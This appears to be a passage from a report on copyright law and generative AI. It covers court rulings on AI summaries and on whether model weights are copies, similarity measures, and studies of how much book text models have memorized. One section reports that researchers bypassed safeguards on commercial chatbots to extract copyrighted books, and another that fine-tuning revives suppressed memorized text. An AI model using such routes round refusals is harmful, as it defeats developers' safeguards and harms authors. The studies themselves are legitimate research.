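More than a hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that a growing number concern the models' outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court rejected the theory that every output of a model trained on a book infringes that book. Owners therefore have to identify particular outputs and show that they are similar to their works.

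Judge Stein has ruled on summaries twice, with opposite results. In April 2025 he considered a complaint by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom that publishes the magazine *Mother Jones*. The center objected to what it called abridgments of its articles by ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Stein compared the examples in the center's exhibit with the articles in theme, sequence, pace, setting and overall feel.

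Most of the abridgments were detailed lists of bullet points. Judge Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York wrote that they shared facts with the articles but differed "in style, tone, length, and sentence structure". He held that they were not substantially similar as a matter of law and dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the center cannot amend and refile it. The dismissal covered only the abridgments in that exhibit and left the center's claims over word-for-word copying in place.

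On October 27, 2025, Stein let a similar claim by a group of novelists go ahead in *In re OpenAI*. He relied on two ChatGPT outputs about the work of George R. R. Martin. One summarized *A Game of Thrones*, and the other outlined an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), Stein thought the summary conveyed the tone and feel of the novel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He concluded that a reasonable jury applying the more discerning observer test could find the summary substantially similar to the novel.

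OpenAI had argued that its summaries of novels were like the news summaries in the April case. Stein answered in a footnote that the news summaries had only restated facts and other unprotected material. The two rulings are consistent under the reasoning in the quiz book case. The bullet points about a *Mother Jones* investigation and the summary of *A Game of Thrones* both condensed someone else's work into new sentences, but the summary of the novel retold material that Martin had invented.

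The October ruling decided only a motion to dismiss, which comes before most of the evidence, and Stein expressed no view on fair use. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) quotes him as saying that the authors' other examples were "by and large, significantly less detailed" than the two about Martin. He saw no need to rule on those, since a few plausible examples were enough for the claim to proceed.

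Two weeks later, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court ruled in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. News and magazine publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian developer, over what they called "substitutive summaries", which people read instead of the articles. Cohere replied that its model, Command, put the facts into new and original sentences.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) reports that McMahon compared the articles with 75 examples submitted by the publishers. Command repeated articles verbatim in 50 of them and mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase in the other 25. McMahon pointed out that some outputs copied entire paragraphs, so the texts plainly shared more than facts, and she denied Cohere's motion to dismiss. News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss* notes that Cohere had not challenged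 some of the publishers' other claims at this stage, including the claim over copying articles for training.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World suggests that Cohere may have meant its argument to cover only outputs that did not repeat articles word for word, and that McMahon didn't read it that way. Her ruling therefore gives little guidance on a summary written entirely in new words. Calling such a summary "substitutive" doesn't help to decide whether it infringes either. Whether people read a summary instead of the article matters for fair use, where courts consider harm to the market, but it doesn't make the two texts more alike. Under Stein's reasoning in April, a bare list of an article's facts would not infringe even if every reader read the list instead of the article.

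### Do these rulings protect plots and facts?

The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, called the October ruling a "fundamental assault" on the idea-expression distinction for fiction. He reads it as suggesting that short summaries of popular novels very likely infringe unless they are fair use, which would put thousands of Wikipedia entries at risk. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* adds that fair use offers little help to someone who has to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars to get a ruling on it.

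The usual reply is that a motion to dismiss tests only whether a claim is plausible. Stein repeated the rule in his *Opinion & Order* (2025) in a related case that December. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and doesn't choose between two plausible readings of them. On this view, Stein held only that the novelists may try to prove their case. He found only that a jury could think the outputs were substantially similar, although Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* describes him as finding that they were.

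This reply is right about the outcome but doesn't fully answer Sag. Stein had the summary in front of him, and no later evidence will change its text. In April he had also permanently dismissed the newsroom's claim on the same kind of motion. By letting the novelists' claim continue, he accepted that a summary can infringe by taking plot, setting and characters.

But courts in New York had accepted that long before chatbots, in the *Twin Peaks* and *Seinfeld* cases, so "assault" seems too strong. Sag's worry about length is more convincing. Stein gave no indication of how general a summary of a novel has to be before it takes only ideas, so a Wikipedia editor can't tell from the ruling how much detail is safe to include.

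### The arguments in 2026

The question went back to Stein in September 2026, when both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the evidence leaves no real dispute. OpenAI (2026) argues that its summaries of the authors' books have not hurt sales and are "no different from commonplace excerpts or summaries" that people can read online for free. This argument is reasonable on market harm but weaker on similarity, since the free summaries might themselves depend on fair use.

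Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) says that OpenAI used the books to encode "word choice, syntax, turns of phrase, characters, and other protected elements" in its models. Its main arguments concern downloading, training and competition from AI-generated books, not whether a particular summary infringes.

In the newspapers' cases, OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says that the court has already rejected the claim that its models infringe by summarizing facts. The April 2025 opinion it cites supports OpenAI on bullet points like the newsroom's, but the court did not consider the *Times*'s own examples in that opinion. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), from June, still alleges that OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools closely summarize its articles, sometimes in detail. A long summary that kept a reporter's structure,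 emphasis and imagery could resemble the original article in ways that a list of facts does not.

In these disputes, judges still have to decide how detailed a summary of a novel can be before it copies protected expression, when a news summary copies more than facts, and whether fair use excuses either kind of copying.

### Measuring similarity by machine

A developer can't ask a jury about every output, so researchers have tried to measure similarity automatically. Most measures count shared wording, such as the longest run of words that appears in both texts. These measures would detect the paragraphs Command copied, but they would miss the night train example and probably most of the *Game of Thrones* summary.

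Another approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, so a program can compare two texts that share few words. This catches some paraphrases of protected expression that counting words misses, but it also gives a high score to any accurate account of the same earthquake, even if the two texts share only facts that anyone may use. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, argue that both kinds of measure are poorly suited to judging style and structure.

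CopyBench, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, measures the copying of story elements as well as words. The researchers had models write stories from prompts based on copyrighted fiction, then counted how many events and characters from the original appeared. Smaller models seldom copied long passages word for word, but some reused events and characters, and larger models did more of both. Some methods that reduced verbatim copying left the reuse of events and characters largely unchanged, so a developer who tested only for verbatim copying could wrongly conclude that a model had stopped copying from the original.

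However, CopyBench has no step like filtration. It counts a wedding between the children of feuding families as a copied event, even though anyone may use that plot element under *Nichols*, and gives it the same weight as a twist that only one novelist has thought of.

AIStorySimilarity, a 2024 system by Chun, compares stories by plot, character and theme. Scharrenberg and Sun report that its scores correlated with human readers' scores at 0.72 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is a good result for a measure of how similar two stories seem, but the readers did not judge whether the similar parts were protected.

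Scharrenberg and Sun's system, PSALM, tries to take copyright law into account. A language model compares two texts on features such as plot, characters, scenes, narrative voice and writing style. It answers narrower questions about each feature by choosing one of five levels of similarity, and the system combines the answers into scores. Separate evaluators check whether the similarity comes from stock scenes and whether an EU exception for quotation, parody or pastiche might apply.

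This is closer to what a court does, but PSALM counts similar writing style towards infringement, and copyright generally doesn't protect style as such. Scharrenberg and Sun, who also found traces of an author's style in a model after unlearning, say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. Stein's two rulings would be a useful first check. The newsroom's bullet points and the summary of *A Game of Thrones* both follow their originals closely in content, but a measure consistent with US copyright law should score the bullet points much lower.

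## How much protected text have language models memorized?

Most studies of memorization measure how much of a text's wording a model can reproduce exactly or nearly so, and don't consider plot or style. Their results are easier to check than a judgment of substantial similarity, but they measure protected expression only indirectly. They suggest that the typical model has memorized little of most books, although some models have memorized a few books almost entirely.

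### Testing one passage

The usual test starts with 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the other 50, called the suffix. Fifty tokens is a little under 40 words.

In the simplest version the model always picks the most likely next token, so the result is a yes or a no. Chatbots usually pick with some randomness, however, and may recite a passage on one try and not on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore measure how probable the suffix is. The model assigns a probability to each token of the suffix, given the prefix and the suffix tokens before it, and the probability of the whole suffix is the product of all 50:

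$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_{50}$$

The tester doesn't need to generate any text to calculate this. Running the passage through the model once gives all 50 probabilities.

Because the probabilities multiply, small changes in each token's probability have a large effect on the probability of the whole suffix. Suppose a model gives each token in a 50-token suffix from the earthquake report a probability of 90%. The probability $p$ of the whole suffix is then $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, and generating it takes an average of $1/p$, or about 194, tries. At 97% per token, it would take four or five tries on average, and at 80%, about 70,000.

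*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, has a probability of 0.1431 of continuing one passage exactly as Fitzgerald wrote it. Getting an exact copy would therefore take an average of $1/0.1431 \approx 7$ tries, though seven tries would all fail about a third of the time. The yes-or-no test misses this passage because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book.

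The exact-match test fails if even one word is changed. If three nearly identical versions of the *Gatsby* passage all count, the probability of a match rises from 0.143 to 0.358. Counting near matches also raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

### How probable is probable enough?

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if a model's probability of generating it is at least 0.001. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model has to give the tokens an average probability of about 87% to reach it. To check that a model couldn't reach it just by predicting English well, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages above the threshold were the copyright notice and some popular quotations. No other passage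 reached even $10^{-15}$.

The threshold is therefore cautious and misses some memorized text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) set their own thresholds by comparing passages from the training data with similar passages that were not in it. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A passage just above such a threshold is much more probable than it would be if the model had not been trained on it, yet a user could prompt the model a trillion times without getting it.

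Memorization of this kind may matter even if the text seems unlikely ever to be read, because how hard a text is to extract depends on the method. The figure of a thousand tries at the 0.001 threshold assumes ordinary random sampling. Cooper and colleagues note that a different way of choosing tokens can sometimes produce a nearly exact copy of such a passage on the first try. Lemley and Cooper also expect courts to decide whether a model's weights count as a copy based on how easily the text can be extracted.

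### Two hundred books

An early version of Cooper and colleagues' study covered 50 books and 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The current version covers 200 books and 14 models. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors suing Meta.

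They tested a new passage about every ten characters, or roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable suffix. The table gives coverage for two books at three probability levels. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
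|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

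All three models were trained on both books. A user could extract more than two fifths of the Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, in pieces that each take two tries or fewer on average, but almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

Memorization varies widely between books, so an average can mislead. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text memorized, but many had more than 10%.

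Popular books tended to score higher, probably because copies and quotations of them appear throughout the training data. Larger models usually memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of similar size. But Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while models of about the same size from DeepSeek and Alibaba covered 3.9% and 5.8%. The researchers attributed much of the variation to developers' training choices, such as whether to remove duplicate documents.

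The scores also depend on how much of the book the tester supplies. With 50-token prefixes, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5%, but with 800-token prefixes it was nearly 80%, so the shorter prefixes greatly underestimated how much of the book was in the weights. Some books stayed close to zero even with longer prefixes, so the method doesn't make every book appear memorized.

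None of this would help someone read a book for free, because extracting a book passage by passage requires already having about half of its text to use as prefixes. In one extreme exception, the researchers started with a few words from the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and many of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and similar details.

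### Commercial models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter. Companies that run their own chatbots can block outputs and train the models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these safeguards stopped the extraction of long passages from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

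The researchers supplied a short piece of a book's opening, and everything after that had to come from the model. They had to bypass safeguards to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to start reciting, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 started without that step. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Approximate cost |
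|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1 |

The shares count only passages with at least 100 matching words in the same order as in the book, with small gaps allowed, so a phrase matched by chance doesn't add to them. The researchers also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the models were trained, and could not get any of the four models to begin reproducing it.

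GPT-4.1's low score still represents about 3,200 words. Its safeguards stopped it at the end of the first chapter, so the score doesn't measure everything it had memorized. When the researchers started again from later chapters, they recovered more text from some books.

This table can't be used to rank the models, because each row is the most successful single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. The Harry Potter novel is also not typical. Most trials recovered 10% or less, even though most of the 13 books in the study were ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly complete versions of four books, two of which (the Harry Potter novel and *1984*) are under copyright in the US.

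A small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text, though. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was about 3,700 words, longer than many magazine articles.

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures describe 2025 products and don't show how much current models have memorized. The more precise tests are hard to repeat on commercial products, which rarely give outsiders token probabilities. Cooper's groups used open models instead for their later measurements in March and July 2026.

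### Extra training can bring a book back

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels and then tested them on 81 other copyrighted books. Their prompts described what happened in a passage instead of quoting its opening.

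Before fine-tuning, an average of only 7.36% of a book's words matched text in GPT-4o's outputs, and no single match was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the figure reached 85 to 90% for some books, and the longest unbroken match was more than 460 words.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's books and tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. Coverage averaged 48.54%. The models couldn't have learned hundreds of consecutive words of other authors' books from Murakami's, so they must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

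A more direct check was possible with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from both before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Coverage was as high as 92% before that training and between 10.5% and 24.5% after it. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again, to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The chatbot training had evidently suppressed the text without removing it, so a developer who tested only the finished chatbot would have badly underestimated how much text the weights still contained.

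To reach their headline figure of 85 to 90%, Liu and colleagues count a word as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that appears in both the book and any of the outputs. Together, the outputs are about a hundred times as long as the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this procedure is invalid because five words are far too few to show memorization. The usual minimum is 50 tokens. Any competent model might write "two cups on the table" without having memorized a novel that contains those words.

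Cooper also argues that the prompts may reveal some of the wording. For example, if a book says "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh, a model could reconstruct the sentence from the summary. Liu and colleagues discard runs of five or more words that also appear in the prompt, but this would not exclude words that the model took from different parts of the prompt.

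Cooper helped write the two earlier studies of books and prefers their stricter measures, but the results also support the objection. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had coverage between 20% and 51% even though none of their outputs matched the corresponding passage for more than 20 words in a row.

The revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* answers part of this. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of unrelated books and found that chance matches covered 0.90% of the text. When they compared a book with outputs written for a different book, the figure was 11.10%. Both are well below 48.54%. Summaries with more of the original wording did not lead to noticeably longer matches.

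These checks make it very unlikely that the long matches came from the prompts, but they are weaker evidence about the short ones. The outputs in the 11.10% comparison came from summaries of the wrong book, so they can't show how often a summary of the right book leads a model to the author's phrases. Measuring that would require running the whole procedure on novels published after the models were trained, as Cooper suggests.

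*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* gives a rough idea of the error, although it used a different method. When the suffix was only ten tokens long, OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore not evidence of memorization. Ten tokens is seven or eight words, which is within the range where most of Liu and colleagues' matches fall.

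In the tests on authors other than Murakami, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, many of which may be stock phrases. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more, or less than 3% of the text of an average book. But runs of more than 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline*, and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. These three figures are much better evidence than the 85 to 90%, and they fit the pattern in the other studies, where a few famous books account for a large share of the memorized text.

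### Long passages and original ones

The 50-token minimum exists to rule out coincidence. A match of that length is good evidence that the model learned the words from its training data, but much weaker evidence that the words are protected, which somebody claiming copyright also has to show.

Many long passages in books belong to no one, or to someone other than the book's author. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) sorted the text that several open models recited and found software licenses, publishers' front matter, Bible passages, and formulaic notices of sales and auctions from old newspapers. A model could meet the 50-token test many times by reciting a software license, without affecting any novelist's rights.

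Books contain such text too. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They could extract only four short passages, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A coverage score counts those words as memorized text from Coates's book, although he didn't write them.

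A length minimum can also exclude short original phrases. If the reporter's "like commuters on the last train" were the only match, it would fail the 50-token test. Liu and colleagues' five-word minimum would count it, but would give it no more weight than "two cups on the table". Lowering the minimum includes more original phrases and more ordinary ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

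The length of a memorized passage is a better measure of copied protected expression for some kinds of writing than for others. Fifty consecutive words from *Coraline* almost certainly contain choices that Gaiman made, since he invented the events as well as the sentences. Fifty words from an earthquake bulletin might consist of a place, a time, a magnitude and the standard phrases that connect them. A model could get the same score for reciting either passage if the score depends only on length.

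Excluding passages that also appear in many other documents would remove the licenses and the Bible verses from the measure, but it would also remove some of the most original writing. The seven largest models in Cooper and colleagues' comparison had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain lines that are widely quoted online. Those lines are common because readers admired Morrison's writing, which is no reason to treat them as unprotected.

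Like other counts of shared wording, these measures miss expression that a model rewords. For example, GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. In the novel's opening, a tall, gaunt creature comes out of a dark wood, "hard as old bones, with flesh pale as milk." In GPT-4.1's version, a tall, gaunt shadow comes out of the trees, "its armor pale as bone". The researchers noticed that text they did not count often repeated a book's plot elements, themes and character names, but they did not measure how often.

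They were right not to count this as extracted text, although a jury might still find it substantially similar to the novel, as with ChatGPT's summary of the same book.

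## What are courts being asked to decide about models that memorize?

Courts are being asked to decide whether a model that memorizes a book is a copy of it. A computer file of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a copy of the novel, and a company needs a legal excuse to make one without permission. Llama 3.1 70B can generate almost the whole novel from part of its first line, but it contains only weights. Courts in Munich and London have reached different conclusions about whether a model is a copy. Other judges are deciding whether developers may train on a book without the author's permission. If a developer loses on either question, a court then has to decide what to do about the model.

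Whether a model's weights count as a copy matters because a copy can infringe even if nobody reads it. Lemley and Cooper point out that if a model contains a copy of a novel, every duplicate of the model does too. A company could then infringe by downloading an open-weight model to its own server, even if it never asks the model about the book. They think this makes little sense as policy, since it would make damages larger for open models than for closed ones just because of how developers distribute them.

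### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT gave users the lyrics, largely word for word, when they simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and that their weights only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts.

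In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on most points. It reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the models to have produced by coincidence, so the models must contain them. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges thought it made no difference that the lyrics existed as probabilities instead of as a text file.

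The EU's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works to analyze them. The court accepted that this could cover the copying needed to prepare training data, but not a model that keeps the lyrics, since analysis doesn't require keeping them. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. The decision is under appeal.

The same court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against Suno, whose AI generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found four kinds of infringement of six songs, including memorization in the model itself. The judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some of the original data but still count as copies of a picture or a song. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. Because both rulings come from the same regional court, this one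 is not independent support for the OpenAI decision.

In the London case, Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, and it dropped its claim over outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

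Getty argued that a model counts as an infringing copy if making it involved copying. It did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. In November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court rejected Getty's argument. She accepted that something intangible, such as a downloaded model, could be an infringing copy, but held that a model that had never stored or reproduced the photographs was not a copy of them.

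The conflict between this ruling and the Suno decision is smaller than The Freelance suggested when it said that Suno "directly contradicted" the ruling. GEMA showed the Munich judges long passages of lyrics that the models could reproduce, while Getty offered no comparable evidence about its photographs. A British judge could accept everything Smith wrote and still find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the Harry Potter novel.

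Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in the week of November 9, 2026. The title of *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, indicates that the firm expects the decision to leave much unsettled.

### How much effort should extraction take?

US courts have rejected the argument that a model infringes every book it was trained on. According to Lemley and Cooper, courts have not yet considered whether a model that memorized a book is a copy of it. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The U.S. Copyright Office said in its 2025 report that weights can meet this definition, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

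Courts deciding whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized can compare it with older technologies. A compressed music file is a copy because a computer can rebuild the same song from it every time. Microsoft Word contains every letter and punctuation mark in *Harry Potter*, but it isn't a copy of the novel, because a user would have to type in the text to produce it.

Language models fall somewhere between these, and Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a book if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, but it probably doesn't contain one of *Sandman Slim*, since thousands of tries produced no significant part of the text.

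Some books can be extracted from a model only after hundreds or thousands of tries with the same prompt. Lemley and Cooper think the model probably does not contain copies of these books. If a model reproduces a passage once in 1,000 tries, it produces something else the other 999 times, and nobody would say that those other texts were already stored in the model. A model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They find it hard to see why the one infringing output should have been stored in advance when the others were not.

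But the memorized passage may be many thousands of times more probable than any of the other 999 outputs, as they admit, and training on the book made it so. In an earlier article, Cooper and Grimmelmann imagined a jukebox that plays a certain record only half the time. The record is inside the jukebox even when it doesn't play. For them, the probability has to be high enough to rule out coincidence, not just above zero, because a model gives every possible text some tiny probability.

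The two approaches can lead to different results for the same passage. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of continuing a passage from a novel word for word. Cooper's group found that the chance for comparable books published after training was at most about $10^{-16}$, so this passage is at least ten million times too probable to be a coincidence:

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-16}} = 10^{7}$$

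The passage is in the model by Cooper and Grimmelmann's reasoning, but it probably isn't a copy under the functional test, because nobody is going to enter a prompt a billion times. Cooper co-wrote both articles, and Lemley and Cooper reconcile them by treating the coincidence standard as proof of memorization, which may not amount to a copy in the legal sense.

The choice between these approaches affects what unlearning has to achieve. Under the functional test, a model might no longer contain a copy of a book if a developer trained it until the book became very hard to extract, even if traces of the text remained. Under the coincidence standard, the developer would have to remove the traces too.

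Under the functional test, if researchers find a better extraction method, a model could turn out to contain a copy of a book that it didn't previously seem to contain, even though its weights hadn't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept this awkward consequence.

Some scholars would prefer that memorization not count as copying. Lemley and Cooper discuss an argument by Adi Haviv and colleagues, who compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan contains some information about what the person saw, but a separate program has to turn it into an image. Haviv and colleagues think prompts play a similar role to that program in extraction.

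Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model generates the text itself. A well-designed test also rules out the prompt as the source of the words. They are right when a model recites a novel from part of its first line, though the comparison is more reasonable when a test's prompt summarizes the passage. They would like the law to ignore copies that never reach anyone, but they doubt that it does, since copyright covers even unpublished letters.

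A developer could still have a defense if a court found a copy of a work in its model's weights. If its safeguards made the text nearly impossible to extract, it could argue that the copying was trivial, or *de minimis*. Courts have applied this rule to works that appear briefly in the background of a film, and Lemley and Cooper concede that applying it to a model would extend it. The developer could also argue fair use, the main issue in the American cases so far.

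### What training takes from a book

To decide whether a use is fair, US courts consider its purpose, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to excuse a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character.

Developers copy whole books to train their models, so they can't claim to have copied only facts. They argue instead that they copy the books so that models can learn about the world and how language works, and that copyright doesn't protect this knowledge. Authors answer that books are good training data because of how their authors chose and arranged the words.

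Two federal judges in San Francisco considered these arguments in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. He compared Claude to a person who reads the modern classics, memorizes them and then writes in a blend of their styles. He reasoned that this would not infringe because copyright doesn't cover the methods and principles a writer learns from other books.

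Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books almost word for word. This didn't change the result, because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic had placed filtering software between the models and their users. Alsup wrote that the authors would have "a different case" if users had seen infringing outputs.

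Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued over the Llama models. Meta had argued that it wanted only statistical relationships between words. Chhabria disagreed that this made the books' creativity irrelevant, because those relationships come from authors' choices of words and sentence structure. He still found Meta's use highly transformative.

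The evidence in *Kadrey* was that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, even when experts designed prompts to make it do so. Later measurements of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* are consistent with this, but a case over *1984* would have had very different evidence.

The two judges disagreed about competition from AI-generated books. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because a model lets one person produce countless books in a fraction of the time. He suggested that market dilution, in which a flood of competing books reduces demand for the originals, could defeat fair use in many cases, but the authors in his case had offered almost no evidence of it.

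In a report published a month before these rulings, the Copyright Office rejected the idea that training makes no use of expression. It noted that models learn how writers select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". The Office thought that training would often be transformative but that some commercial uses would go beyond fair use, especially if the developer used pirated books and the model's outputs competed with them. It also endorsed the theory of market dilution, which Lemley and Cooper say existing cases flatly reject.

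Chhabria and the Copyright Office seem right that training uses a work's expression as well as its facts, because next-token training learns facts and wording together. But fair use can excuse the use of expression, so this point doesn't decide the case.

### The New York cases

Judge Sidney Stein must now consider the same arguments on summary judgment in *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen cases, including those brought by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. On November 6, 2026, he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, as Hendrix reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

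The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them. The plaintiffs describe the training as unlicensed copying to make competing products.

Matthew Sag, who had criticized Stein's ruling on summaries of novels, submitted a brief that supports neither side but would help OpenAI on the main point. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that copying is fair use if it doesn't communicate an author's original expression to a new audience and doesn't significantly harm the market. He relies on cases such as *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine that showed only snippets.

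Sag would judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". He considers claims that models "absorb" the expressive value of books too vague to matter. On this view, a novel that researchers can extract only with special prompts counts for little compared with articles that a model reproduces for ordinary users.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite position in its brief. It argues that training has no transformative purpose and that Google's book search was different. One difference is that a search engine sends readers to books, while a chatbot writes text they may read instead. The Copyright Alliance also argues that developers who train without permission harm an existing licensing market, and lists deals that OpenAI, Amazon and others have signed with publishers.

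Sag answers that licensing on the scale of the internet is impossible and that copyright owners can't control the market for transformative uses. He adds that some of the deals pay for access to material or avoid a lawsuit, so they don't prove that a broader market exists. This is a fair point about individual deals, but it weakens as publishers sign more of them.

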